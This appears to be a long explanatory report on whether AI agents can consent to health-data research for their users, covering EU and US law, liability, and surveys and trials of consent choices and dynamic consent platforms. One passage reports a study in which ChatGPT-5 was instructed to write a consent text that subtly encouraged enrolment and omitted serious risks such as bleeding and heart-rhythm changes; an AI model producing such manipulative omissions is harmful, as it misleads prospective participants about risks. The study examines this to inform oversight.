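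Other changes would make research easier. In an interim note, the Council of the EU proposes to treat scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, with no separate test. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council's final position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

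### US research rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on who funds the study and who holds the data.

The Common Rule is the federal regulation on research with people that US agencies conduct or fund. It normally requires researchers to obtain "legally effective informed consent" from the participant or her legally authorised representative. They must give that person the information a reasonable person would want and a chance to discuss it.

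Software doesn't fit the definition of a legally authorised representative, though the role looks like a natural one for an agent. The representative must be an individual, or a judicial or other body, with authority under the law to consent for the participant. The company that runs the agent might claim to be such a body, but it would still need a law giving it that authority. Where no law covers the matter, an institution's policy can allow someone to act as the representative, but only an individual. In practice, representatives mostly act for people who can't decide for themselves.

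Research on de-identified hospital records often falls outside the Common Rule, in which case the rule doesn't require consent. In the example, however, the university writes to the user. The Common Rule also covers data that researchers obtain by interacting with a living person, which includes communicating with them. If she replies, the study probably involves a human subject even if her data arrives without her name. If only her agent replies, it is unclear whether the researchers have interacted with her.

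An agent's refusal could also have more effect than its user expects. Researchers may ask for broad consent to store identifiable data and use it in later studies. If a person refuses, an ethics committee cannot waive the consent requirement for those uses. If an agent's refusal counts as its user's, an agent that automatically declined such a request might therefore exclude the user from research that the committee could otherwise have allowed.

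### HIPAA and the gap around consumer apps

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle data for them. A hospital normally needs a patient's signed authorisation before it gives a study her identifiable records. The form must describe the data, identify who may disclose and receive it, and state the purpose and when the permission expires, which can be the end of the study. A personal representative may sign for the patient only if they have legal authority to make her healthcare decisions.

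The hospital can share de-identified data without an authorisation. Under HIPAA, it can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The identifiers include dates more precise than a year, so a daily sleep record would need either its dates removed or an expert's determination.

HIPAA generally doesn't cover records in a consumer app. If the user connects her hospital's patient portal to ChatGPT, the hospital must still protect its own copy, but HIPAA doesn't cover the app's copy unless the company that runs the app is working for the hospital. It usually doesn't cover readings from a watch she bought herself either. An agent could therefore send the university the same medication list that the hospital would need a signed form to release.

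The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) partly fills this gap. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices and enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps outside HIPAA. A 2024 update clarified that a breach includes an app's own unauthorised disclosure as well as a hack. In 2023 the FTC used the earlier version of the rule against GoodRx, a drug discount company that had shared users' health information with Facebook and Google. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

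### State laws and California's authorised agents

Some states have stricter laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, lets a company share a person's health data only with her consent or when sharing is necessary to provide a service she requested. Consent to sharing must be separate from consent to collection, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Anyone selling the data needs her signed authorisation, which expires after a year. The act exempts information used in certain research under ethics committee oversight, and this exemption may cover the university's study. Nevada has a similar law but, unlike Washington's, it doesn't give individuals a right to sue.

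The nearest existing model for an AI agent is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets a consumer appoint an authorised agent to ask a business to disclose, correct or delete her data, or to tell it not to sell the data. The agent must be a person or a business entity, so the company that runs an AI agent might qualify, but the software would not. A business can demand proof of signed permission. For requests to access, correct or delete data, it can usually also ask the consumer to confirm her identity or the appointment. The agent may not use her information for unrelated purposes.

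Software can opt out for her more directly. Businesses covered by the act must honour a browser's opt-out signal, such as Global Privacy Control. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer one.

These powers don't include consenting to research. The act's definition of consent allows a guardian, a conservator or someone with power of attorney to agree for the consumer, but it doesn't list an authorised agent with ordinary signed permission. The act also applies mainly to for-profit businesses, so it gives her agent little leverage over a university.

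### Why a valid contract is not valid consent

If the agent bought its user a fitness watch, the purchase would probably bind her. Every US state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999. Under the act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviews what they do. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

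Extending this to research raises two problems. The uniform act covers business, commercial and governmental affairs, and a volunteer who gives data to a university may not be engaged in any of these. The larger problem is that contract law mainly protects the other party's reasonable reliance on what someone appears to have agreed to, so people are routinely bound by terms they never read, whereas consent to research protects the participant, who is supposed to understand what will happen and can normally leave.

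Some scholars want contract law to move closer to informed consent. Pasquale and Carter endorse Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu's proposal that courts enforce online terms only if the company communicated them cooperatively enough to produce a shared meaning. Even under that reform, Pasquale and Carter expect people to use agents mostly to reject objectionable terms rather than to negotiate.

In a paid study, an AI agent could perhaps make a binding contract about payment without giving valid consent to the research. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent can consent to research on behalf of a capable adult.

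### The example request in the EU and the United States

The same request meets different rules depending on where the user and the university are.

| Part of the request | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Medication list | The study needs explicit consent or a law that permits the research. | A hospital usually needs authorisation to release it with identifiers. HIPAA generally doesn't cover the agent's copy. |
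| Heart rate and sleep | The rules for health data apply. | Data from a consumer device is usually outside HIPAA, but state laws may apply. |
| Phone-use logs | These are personal data, and become health data if researchers draw conclusions about her health from them. | They are outside HIPAA. Washington's law can cover health information inferred from them. |
| Drug company | The university must identify it if it is also a controller. | A HIPAA authorisation must identify recipients, at least by class. |
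| Future uses | Broad consent needs a described area of research and safeguards. | Under the Common Rule, the consent form must state whether researchers may remove identifiers and reuse the data without asking again. |

In the EU, the user's remark about helping medical research is not explicit consent to any of this. The university could rely on a research law instead, but the remark still wouldn't be an instruction to her agent. The agent should show her the request and let her agree in her own words.

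The GDPR may still apply to the data after her name is removed. In a 2025 case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who can't reasonably trace it to anyone. The drug company might therefore not have some duties that the university still has.

In the United States, a federally funded university would also do best to get the user's own signature, since neither her remark nor the agent's access makes the agent her representative. But her legal protection can be weakest against the requesters she trusts least. If a technology company asked for the same data for a privately funded study, the Common Rule and HIPAA might not apply. She would then depend on state law and the FTC, unless the study involved a drug or device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

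### Who answers for an unwanted share

If an agent sends researchers all of a user's data when she would have refused, she has broken no data protection rule, because the data is her own. US law may still treat the agent's act as hers. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. That approach works tolerably for a mistaken purchase, which she can often return.

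The university is the easiest party to hold responsible in the EU. If it relies on consent as the data controller, it must be able to show that the person consented, and a message from her agent may not be enough. If the consent is invalid and no other legal basis applies, she can demand that the university delete her data. She can also seek compensation, but only if the infringement caused her damage, which can include distress.

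The agent's provider may be liable too. If it decides why and how the agent shares data, it is a controller and needs its own legal basis for the transfer. It can't rely on the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities, which applies only to individuals. If the provider and the university are both responsible for damage from the same processing, the person harmed can claim the full amount from either.

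The EU's new product liability rules will add little. They cover software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but they don't count a privacy violation alone as damage. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

Remedies in the US are less consistent. Individuals can't sue under the Common Rule or HIPAA, although regulators can act against institutions covered by those rules. The user might sue the provider for negligence, breach of contract or a violation of Washington's health-data law, but the provider's terms may limit damages, and federal courts require a concrete injury. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

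The requester should generally be held responsible first, because it chose to ask for the data and can easily have the user confirm before accepting it. If the agent ignored a clear limit the user had set, the provider should bear more of the responsibility. A university that received a convincing but false confirmation from the agent would have a reasonable claim against the provider, but it would still have to stop using the user's data.

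## Surveys and randomised trials of how people choose to share data

The law mostly requires users to decide for themselves whether to share their data, so an agent has to judge when to ask and, if it filters requests, what the user would probably say. Researchers have been asking people about sharing health data for more than twenty years, and a few have randomly assigned participants to different consent forms. Hardly any of the participants had an AI agent, but the results show how much people differ and how easily the design of a form changes their answers.

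### Who receives the data and what it contains

In *We Need Granular Sharing of De-Identified Data—But Will Patients Engage?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 523 US patients tried a prototype website for sharing de-identified medical records. They chose yes or no for ten types of data and three kinds of recipient: companies, non-profit organisations (including universities) and government agencies. Fewer than 40 percent would share information about pregnancies with any kind of recipient, though more than half of the patients were men, and some may have declined because they had nothing to report. Only 36 percent would share general clinical information with government agencies. That category includes heart rate and medications, both sought for the sleep study. For most other types of data, more than half said yes.

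These choices had no consequences, and the patients were fairly young, with a median age of 35. Lu and colleagues treat the results as a sign of people's concerns rather than a forecast of what they would do.

Patients also worried more about de-identified data than did the 16 health system leaders the same team interviewed, who generally saw little risk in it. Some patients weren't sure whether anyone could trace the data back to them, and one feared that insurers would use it to refuse coverage or raise premiums.

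People are much more likely to want to be asked before their data is shared if it is identifiable. In *Sharing genomic data from clinical testing with researchers*, a survey of about 1,490 people in Queensland, Australia, 86 percent said the health service should ask permission before giving researchers identifiable genomic data, compared with 36 percent for anonymous data. But the question described the data as anonymous, and many of the American patients did not take anonymity for granted. An agent that stops asking about de-identified data therefore relies on its user believing that de-identification works.

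Reservations about companies are common. *Public attitudes towards genomic data sharing*, an online survey in one Canadian province, found that 57 percent of respondents thought it important whether anyone would profit from their samples, and 45 percent whether a private company was doing the research. Ethics approval and oversight were rated very important by 84 percent. The user who said "not companies" shares a common concern, and she may care just as much about oversight even though she didn't mention it.

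### How far people disagree about broad consent

*Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2015) reviewed ten studies of people who had been through a biobank's consent process. In one, 59.8 percent of 279 patients, most of them in Spain, wanted some limit on their consent. In another, 85.9 percent of 930 Swedish participants accepted that regional ethics committees could decide for them how their donated blood was used.

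These figures are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. The Spanish study measured which kind of consent patients preferred, and the Swedish study measured whether they accepted a particular arrangement. Someone can prefer to set limits and still find it acceptable for a committee to decide. People will therefore seem more relaxed in a survey that measures only acceptance than in one that measures preference, and an agent's designer could cite either to justify a default.

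Muller, van Thiel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 902 members of a Dutch university hospital's patient panel for *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse*. Of these members, 82 percent would consent to a broad range of research questions, and 61 percent would consent provided they knew the specific question. When they had to choose, 70 percent preferred broad consent. Yet about a quarter strongly favoured being asked again before new research reused their data, and a third didn't care how often they were asked.

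The panel consists of volunteers who want to help the hospital, and more than 60 percent of respondents were over 60, so support for research is probably higher in this group than among the public. Even in this group, an agent that assumed everyone preferred broad consent would have been wrong about three people in ten.

People's memories of what they agreed to are also poor. D'Abramo and colleagues describe a US study in which over a quarter of the 229 participants did not remember signing a consent form for a genomic study. Most could not correctly say who they had agreed to share their data with, although participants felt they had understood enough to decide. In the Swedish study, only about a third believed they could withdraw. An agent could help a lot just by keeping a copy of each agreement. It should also be wary of treating its user's memory of a past agreement as a record.

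### When an AI sends the information

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people set different limits when an AI communicates for someone. They recruited 169 US adults and showed each of them ten everyday scenarios, such as a person telling one friend about another friend's recent trauma. Each scenario had nine versions of the message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. Some participants imagined a human sending the message, and others imagined an AI assistant sending it automatically. Participants also took different roles, as the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about.

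The AI made no significant difference to how many messages people accepted overall, but it made them less tolerant of identifying details. Tolerance fell most among recipients when senders shared their own information. These recipients were 28 to 30 percentage points less likely to accept a fully identifiable message if an AI sent it. People who imagined sharing their own information were also less willing to let an AI identify them.

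If this carries over to research, users may be no more bothered by an agent sending de-identified sleep data than by sending it themselves, but they may object if it attaches a name. This is a guess, because Guo and colleagues used personal messages that mostly went to people the sender knew, they chose scenarios that broke ordinary privacy norms, and their participants had nothing at stake.

The same data shows that a rule learned in one setting may be of little help in another. One person's judgments in two scenarios matched 64 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for judgments by two people in the same scenario and role. What a user let her agent say about a friend's divorce may therefore be a weak guide to what she would let it tell a university.

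People who connect their medical records to an agent may also differ from those who answer surveys. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that, in a US survey by Ipsos for the publisher Wolters Kluwer, people were less willing to use AI for healthcare if it needed access to their personal data. Those who connect their records anyway might be more willing to share data in general, or they might trust only their own assistant. The survey did not cover research, so its results don't show which is true.

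### Real choices on different forms

The best evidence on what people choose comes from *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a study during which two university medical centres in Southern California honoured their patients' choices. Each patient decided which parts of their medical record and which biological samples to share with researchers at their own institution, at other non-profit institutions and at companies. Patients could change their choices at any time and received regular reports on research that used their records.

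Of the 1,246 patients who completed the form, 23 percent shared everything with everyone and 4 percent shared nothing. The other 73 percent shared selectively, so a form that offered only "all" or "nothing" would have misrepresented most patients. The table shows their choices for items similar to those in the sleep study's request and, for comparison, their choices for telephone numbers. The rows don't quite add up to 100 percent because a few patients chose unusual combinations.

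| Item | Shared with nobody | Own institution only | Own institution and non-profits | All three, including companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 7% | 29% | 20% | 43% |
| Exercise level | 8% | 28% | 20% | 42% |
| Medications (other than for mental health) | 9% | 30% | 19% | 41% |
| Medications for mental health | 10% | 30% | 19% | 40% |
| Telephone number | 15% | 39% | 15% | 30% |

The recipient mattered far more than the kind of clinical data. Patients were almost as willing to share data on mental health medications as on other medications, but about nine in ten shared their vital signs with their own institution and fewer than half shared them with companies. In the example, the university may not be where the user receives her care, and a drug company is involved. Both facts make her less likely to agree than if the data were going to her own hospital.

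Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned patients to different forms. Some patients had to tick the items they wanted to share (opt-in), while others had to untick the items they didn't (opt-out). Patients shared more with the opt-out form, and the difference was statistically significant for all 59 items, or all but one after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Listing 18 broad categories instead of all 59 items made much less difference.

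Past choices are hard to use as instructions for an agent, because the same person might leave a box ticked on an opt-out form but never tick it on an opt-in form. If her agent copies her preferences from the opt-out form, it also copies the effect of the default. The agent should at least record which kind of form she used, and treat a box she unticked as better evidence of her preferences than one she left alone.

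About 31 percent of the study's eligible patients never completed the form, and those who did were patients at academic hospitals in one region. The assignment was not fully random, because the 40 patients who used paper could only get the opt-in version.

### Second thoughts about genome data

An earlier trial at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston tested what happens when people learn more after deciding. *To share or not to share* (2011) describes 323 adults who were joining one of six genome studies. Researchers randomly gave them one of three consent forms:

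- The traditional form asked them to agree to public release of their genomic data and offered no alternative.
- The binary form let them choose between public release and no release.
- The tiered form added a third option, release only through a database with controlled access.

At first, 84 percent of participants agreed to public release. At a follow-up visit, the researchers went through all three forms in detail and let people change their minds. 53 percent then chose public release, 33 percent chose controlled access, and 14 percent chose not to share their data. Only one person declined to take part in the genome research because of concerns about data sharing.

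An agent's faithfulness could be judged against a person's first answer or her answer after reflection, among other standards, and the trial comes close to comparing these two. An agent that reproduced every first answer would have published the data of about three in ten people who did not want that once they knew more. Most of them would still have agreed to some form of sharing, which suggests that an agent asked to share everything should ask whether the study accepts less.

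It's unclear how much of the change came from better understanding. About two-thirds of the participants had not been offered controlled access on their original form, so some may have wanted it from the start. The trial took place at a single institution in 2008 and 2009, and people who join a genome study may be more open to sharing data than most.

### Comparing consent models

When researchers describe only one consent model to each person, the model often makes little difference to whether people say they would take part. An experiment in 11 US healthcare systems randomly gave 13,000 people one of three descriptions of a biobank: tiered consent with controlled data sharing, broad consent with controlled sharing, or broad consent with open sharing. About 66 percent said they would take part, with no difference between the descriptions. However, the biobank was hypothetical, and only 16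 percent of the people invited responded.

*A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions* found a modest difference in willingness to share between consent models in a similar experiment with 2,601 adults. Between 72 and 75 percent would share samples and data if they could choose study by study, choose from a menu or use dynamic consent, compared with 64 percent under broad consent. People were equally willing to share under all four models when the descriptions included an extra sentence promising a website that would show which studies were using a person's data and what each had learned.

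People may therefore want to know what happens to their data at least as much as they want to control it. An agent could provide much of this information without deciding anything, by telling its user which studies hold her data and what they have found. It could only do this if researchers publish that information or send it to her.

Support for broad consent falls when people can see the alternatives. *Genes, cells, and biobanks* cites a nationally representative US survey in which nearly 44 percent found blanket consent unacceptable and 38 percent thought it the worst of the options listed. The paper also cites research in which many people dislike broad or blanket consent when alternatives are available. Someone who agrees to broad consent in a study that offers nothing else may therefore have chosen a different consent model if given the option, and an agent would be wrong to treat that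 agreement as a preference for broad consent.

Few randomised trials have tested dynamic consent. Kim and colleagues gave every patient a system with most features of dynamic consent, so their results can't show what those features added. The University of Sydney's *Consent for genomic tests in cancer* is a registered pilot trial with 120 participants that began in July 2025. It tests a dynamic consent platform and a list of suggested questions with people who had just joined a cancer genomics programme. They had already consented, so they could only consider the platform hypothetically. A trial that followed people for several years would be more useful, because it could show how often they changed their choices.

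### Meta consent on a phone

Ploug and Holm tried out meta consent in Denmark in 2016. Their study, *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, invited a representative sample of 1,000 adults to use a smartphone app in which they chose how researchers should ask them in future. The 221 people who completed it made these choices about different kinds of research:

| Kind of research | Never allow | Ask about every study | Broad consent | Always allow |
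|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1% | 30% | 24% | 45% |
| Private, non-commercial | 2% | 51% | 24% | 24% |
| Private, commercial | 4% | 62% | 19% | 15% |
| International | 3% | 55% | 21% | 21% |

Only 4 percent of the Danes refused commercial research outright, whereas 47 percent of Kim and colleagues' Californian patients declined to share with companies. Danes may trust companies more, but their form also let them answer "ask me", while the Californians could say only yes or no to each recipient. Many people who refuse companies on a yes-or-no form may want to review each request.

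That gives some support to reading the user's "not companies" as an instruction to ask her when a company is involved. It also gives the agent a reason to check by offering her all four options. The evidence is too limited to justify overriding a clear refusal.

More than three-quarters of participants rated the app and its choices as easy or very easy, and 89 percent thought it important that citizens have such a choice. Half finished within about four and a half minutes, including the introduction and a short questionnaire. The researchers did not test whether people understood what they chose. They collected only anonymous data, so the choices did not affect how participants' records were used.

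Meta-consent also has support outside Denmark. In *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, eight focus groups in Quebec saw it as a credible alternative to current consent models, provided that, among other conditions, society found the default settings acceptable. For an agent, that condition would apply to the settings it uses before its user has expressed a preference.

### What people say and what they do

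For genomic data, what people say they would do is fairly close to what they do. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* reports that 60 percent of more than 4,600 US adults said they were willing to take part in genomic research. At a cancer biobank in Texas, 122 of 194 participants (63 percent) agreed to open release of their data. The comparison is loose, though, because the biobank's participants had already joined and were answering a different question.

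The gap is much larger when sharing takes effort. Among Lu and colleagues' patients, 85 percent said they would use a website to control the sharing of their records. When the Danish researchers offered people a real app and a chance to win a voucher, only 22 percent of those invited completed it. Some had no smartphone, about 40 percent declined, and 84 people opened the link but never finished. The populations and tools differed, so the difference between the two percentages does not measure how often people fail to do what they say. It does suggest that survey answers are a poor guide to whether someone will make the effort.

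This probably affects behavioural data such as phone-use logs more than hospital records. The Californian patients could share their recorded exercise level by ticking a box or leaving it ticked, whereas people donating phone logs would normally have to find them, export them and upload the file. Many people who sincerely say they would help will never get that far, and a low donation rate can't show whether they were unwilling or just busy.

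An agent could turn a lot of real goodwill into useful data because it can do the work of sharing in seconds. But the effort of sharing data themselves also gives people time to change their minds, and it protects some who said yes to a survey without thinking. If an agent acts on a general statement of willingness, the user loses that protection, so the agent should show her the actual file before sending it for the first time.

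Low opt-out rates need the same caution. One of the health system leaders told Lu and colleagues that 0.25% of the institution's patients had opted out of research, and another put the figure in single digits. But a third institution didn't explicitly ask patients at their first visit whether they wanted to opt out, and a fourth had no opt-out procedure. People can't refuse something they don't know about, so an agent shouldn't treat their silence as agreement.

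### AI that explains studies

Most of the evidence that AI helps people understand what they are consenting to comes from medical treatment. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) cites early trials in which AI support may have improved patients' understanding. It also cites one in which patients completed the consent process 11 days sooner, which does not show that they understood it better.

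Two years ago, there was even less evidence on consent for research. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, found only one study that claimed to have used a language model to obtain consent for clinical research, and its system gave fixed responses. No real prototype had yet been tried. A good trial would test participants' knowledge of the study afterwards, because people can feel well informed even when they misremember what they agreed to.

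In the surgical study, 376 UK adults read about Robin, a patient about to have a gallbladder operation. Everyone read the same conversation about the operation's risks and benefits, but the researchers randomly varied whether Robin was talking to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app. Robin then signed the consent form. When the app had led the conversation, about 63 percent strongly agreed that the consent was valid and another 25 percent somewhat agreed. The share who strongly agreed was 89 percent for the junior doctor and 86 percent for the surgeon.

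Participants were less happy with the experience than with its validity. When they imagined being Robin, 36 percent disagreed that they would feel satisfied with the app, while almost nobody disagreed that they would feel satisfied with the surgeon. They also rated their trust in their doctors to give accurate advice at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for medical AI.

In the story, Robin could use the app for two weeks, while the doctors had ten minutes on the morning of the operation, which makes the app's lower ratings more striking. But the app only explained the operation, and Robin personally agreed to it, so high ratings for validity don't mean that people would accept an agent that also answered for them. People may also be less demanding about a study that needs only a data file, because an operation is a bigger decision than sharing sleep data.

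How an explanation affects the decision depends heavily on the instructions used to write it. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* (2026) summarises a case study based on the first human trial of a particular cancer drug. Researchers had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts: a standard one, a strictly neutral one and one that subtly encouraged people to enrol. The encouraging text stressed close monitoring, reversible effects and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two disclosed, including bleeding and a potentially dangerous change in heart rhythm.

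The study covered only one trial and one model, and it compared the texts without testing whether the encouraging version made anyone more likely to enrol. But it shows that a requester could produce such a text with a simple instruction. A reader could not know what was missing without also reading the original information sheet.

Some persuasion is normal when a human researcher explains a study, and Allen and colleagues suggest that a language model should be neither more nor less persuasive. They add that software has an advantage because it leaves a transcript that others can check, which most conversations with researchers do not. They also propose setting the essential information in advance, so that every participant sees it whatever they ask, and using the model only to elaborate on it.

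The user's own agent could apply the same idea to a study's explanations by comparing the study's summary with the full information sheet, listing any risks or recipients the summary leaves out, and showing her the original wording. This would help her only if the agent's maker had not also built it to encourage her to take part. Ethics committees can review the prompts and outputs of a study's chatbot, as TU Braunschweig recommends, but they don't normally review the assistant on a participant's phone.

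## Dynamic consent platforms and opt-out registers in use

A few research projects and England's National Health Service (NHS) have let people change their choices about data for years, but hardly anyone does. This matters for an agent acting on a standing instruction, because a user who has never changed the instruction may still agree with it or may have forgotten it.

### Ten years of dynamic consent in South Tyrol

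The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS) investigates genes, lifestyle and chronic disease in a rural district of northern Italy. It has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 adults joined by 2018. The study collected blood, urine, and information about drug use and psychiatric history.

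Participants first fill in the consent form on a screen at the study centre, where an assistant can help. They agree to research in four broad areas (heart disease, neurology, metabolism and cancer) under specific rules about access and sharing. They must answer every question. Anyone who refuses the examination, or refuses to let the researchers draw up family trees, gets an explanation and can't join if they still refuse. Participants must also accept the storage and processing of their data and samples, and can reverse that only by withdrawing from the study.

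Participants can answer the remaining questions freely and change their answers at any time through a password-protected web page or by phone. The table shows how they answered four of these questions and how many had changed their answers by 2018.

| Question | Answers on joining | People who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share coded data with research partners | 99.7% yes | 5 |
| Share coded data through databases open to other researchers | 98.6% yes | 4 |
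| Let the study contact them again | 99.7% yes | 2 |
| Data and samples after death or incapacity | 86% keep using, 9% anonymise, 5% destroy | 8 |

In another 14 changes, people revised which findings about their own health they wanted to hear. Some people changed several answers, so the changes came from only 22 participants, about one in 600. Half of the changes came within about 18 days of consent, though the latest came more than five years afterwards. In a 2014 survey, participants nevertheless said they valued being able to change their choices.

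Agreement rates were high in CHRIS, whereas most of the Californian patients described earlier shared selectively. This may be because everyone in CHRIS had already volunteered for a local study and agreed to give blood, and because the form didn't ask separately about companies or each type of data. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who work on the study, expect that people may change their choices more often as it shares more data.

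### What people say when researchers ask again

Researchers at a large US DNA biobank surveyed donors about the preference they had stated at enrollment on whether their next of kin could access their samples after the donor's death. Mayo Clinic includes this choice on its biobank's consent form because a family may want the genetic information in the samples. The survey had 1,164 respondents, a response rate of 72 percent.

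Forty percent of respondents gave an answer inconsistent with their original choice. Of these, 94 percent had restricted access when they enrolled but were now comfortable with wider access, and the rest had become less permissive. An agent that kept applying the original answers would often have refused access that respondents now accepted, and would rarely have shared data against their current wishes.

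This was a single preference, and it concerned relatives rather than researchers. People may also be more generous in a survey than on a form that takes effect. But only eight of more than 13,000 CHRIS participants changed their decision about what happens after death. The questions differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests many people change their minds without logging in to record it.

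### Log-ins on two Australian platforms

In *Evaluation of CTRL*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) studied the use of CTRL (pronounced "control"), an Australian consent website, among 600 people in a genetic study of heart conditions. These people had already consented to the study itself, and CTRL let them add choices about future uses of their data.

Only 91 people, or 15 percent, registered. Of the 86 whose visits the researchers could track, 67 logged in just once. Two other people registered but then withdrew from the genetic study. Nobody returned to change a choice between March 2020 and July 2022.

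Unlike the CHRIS participants, these people disagreed about sharing from the start. While 82 percent allowed universities to use their data, only 45 percent allowed companies to. Universal agreement to sharing therefore can't explain the lack of changes.

CTRL also tested whether telling people about new uses of their data would bring them back to the platform. Fifty-eight of the 91 asked for a message whenever the project shared their information for new research. The project has since emailed 50 of them, five twice, and none logged back in. Haas and colleagues cite this as part of their evidence that people weren't tired of being contacted. They may be right, but people who never opened the email wouldn't have logged back in either.

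CTRL set every answer to "Not Sure" by default, which would suit an agent well. When nine people left every answer unchanged, the team contacted them. If the default had been "Yes", those nine would have appeared to consent.

Another Australian platform, built for the ATHENA research programme in Queensland, got a better response after staff phoned people. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with people who had had COVID-19 and had agreed to further contact. Staff selected 99 of them and reached 67, of whom 59 agreed to receive a link. Forty-four logged on, and 22 registered for a new genetic study. The test offered only one study, so it provides little evidence of whether people would come back later.

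### Defaults that fill in later requests

A platform that people rarely revisit has to rely on their original answers. Two systems from California show how this might work for medical records.

The older one, iCONCUR, let patients choose which of 37 categories of data to share and with which kinds of researcher. *Supporting Patients in Managing Electronic Health Records and Biospecimens Consent for Research* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,200 people used it. These appear to be the same patients whose choices Kim and colleagues analysed. The Division of Biomedical Informatics at the University of California, San Diego, says that offering such choices in an earlier pilot did not lead to mass withdrawal.

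Its successor, iAGREE, comes closer to what an agent would do with a standing instruction:

1. The patient sets defaults for each type of data and each kind of recipient (non-profit, for-profit or government).
2. When a study asks for data, the system fills in the form from those defaults.
3. The patient sees who is asking and a short description of the study, and can open the full consent form.
4. She applies her defaults, changes them for this study only, or declines, and can give a reason.
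5. She can later withdraw consent for data that the system hasn't yet shared. Once it has shared the data, she can only prevent future uses.

In the fourth step, the patient still answers each request herself, unlike with an agent that decides alone. But a form filled in from her defaults may sway her, as ticked boxes did in Kim and colleagues' study. Showing her how this request differs from ones she has accepted before would give her a better reason to stop and think.

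Hu and colleagues tested iAGREE with 40 people, more than half of them in their twenties. Most found it easy to use, but some didn't understand what their choices did. One asked whether refusing to share mental health information would stop all sharing. Others weren't sure whether they could change their consent later. Participants asked fewer such questions after the team added explanations.

No evidence yet shows how often people would change their defaults in ordinary use. *Development of the authentication and authorization processes for the iAgree portal* (Soohoo, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes installations at three health systems, but only as a proof of concept with test patients.

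### Participants who would rather not be asked

EXCEED, a study of health and disease around Leicester in England, has more than 10,000 participants who gave broad consent. Wallace and Miola (2021), in *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, held four small discussion sessions and found that participants liked several features of dynamic consent but saw no strong need for them. EXCEED's researchers had expected participants to welcome it.

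The participants relied on trust instead. One man said he had already given his consent and told the researchers "don't bother us with lots and lots of questions". He was content to take part "until I lose faith with the EXCEED study". He also worried that universities might come under political pressure in five or ten years, so his consent depended on conditions that no form had recorded.

Many participants had trouble remembering what they had agreed to and thought a reminder would help. They also wanted outside researchers to approach them through EXCEED, which they expected to vet the requests. One man said he had no way of telling a good drug company from a bad one.

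The participants all belonged to the study's engagement group, so they were probably more loyal than most. They also trusted a particular institution, Leicester. A user who tells her agent to accept university studies may get requests from universities she doesn't know, and her agent can't assume that she would trust them as much as the participants trusted Leicester.

### England's opt-out registers

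Patients across England can opt out of having their information shared for purposes other than their own care. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices* describes two opt-outs. A type 1 opt-out stops information from leaving a patient's general practice (GP) for those purposes. A type 2 opt-out stopped the central NHS data body from passing information on for those purposes, until the national data opt-out replaced it in 2018. According to NHS England's *National data opt out*, a national opt-out stays in place unless the patient changes it, and it still applies after the patient dies.

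Large numbers of people first opted out over care.data, a plan for a national database of patient records that ran from 2013 to 2016 and failed because the public didn't trust it. A much larger surge followed in 2021, when the government announced another central database of GP records. The figures below cover type 2 opt-outs, then national opt-outs. They come from official statistics reported in medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026), Tazare, Henderson and colleagues' *NHS national data opt-outs* (2024), and Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*.

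| Date | Opt-outs in force |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1.23 million (2.2% of patients) |
| July 2018 | 1.60 million |
| End of May 2021 | 1.68 million (2.77%) |
| End of June 2021 | 3.02 million (4.97%) |
| November 2021 | 5.39% |
| January 2024 | 5.40% |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million (5.6%) |
| May 2026 | 5.62% |

More than 1.3 million people opted out in a single month of 2021, after campaigners urged them to act before a June deadline. The opt-out rate more than doubled among people in their forties but hardly changed among those over 90. The rate then almost stopped rising. These figures are totals, so some people could have joined the register while others left, but there was no mass return to sharing data after the government delayed the plan.

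Many people who opted out in 2021 may not have got the protection they wanted. The medical privacy campaign group medConfidential reports that type 1 opt-outs, the ones that keep records inside the GP practice, rose only from 2.59 to 3.3 percent. It blames NHS England for publicising only the national opt-out.

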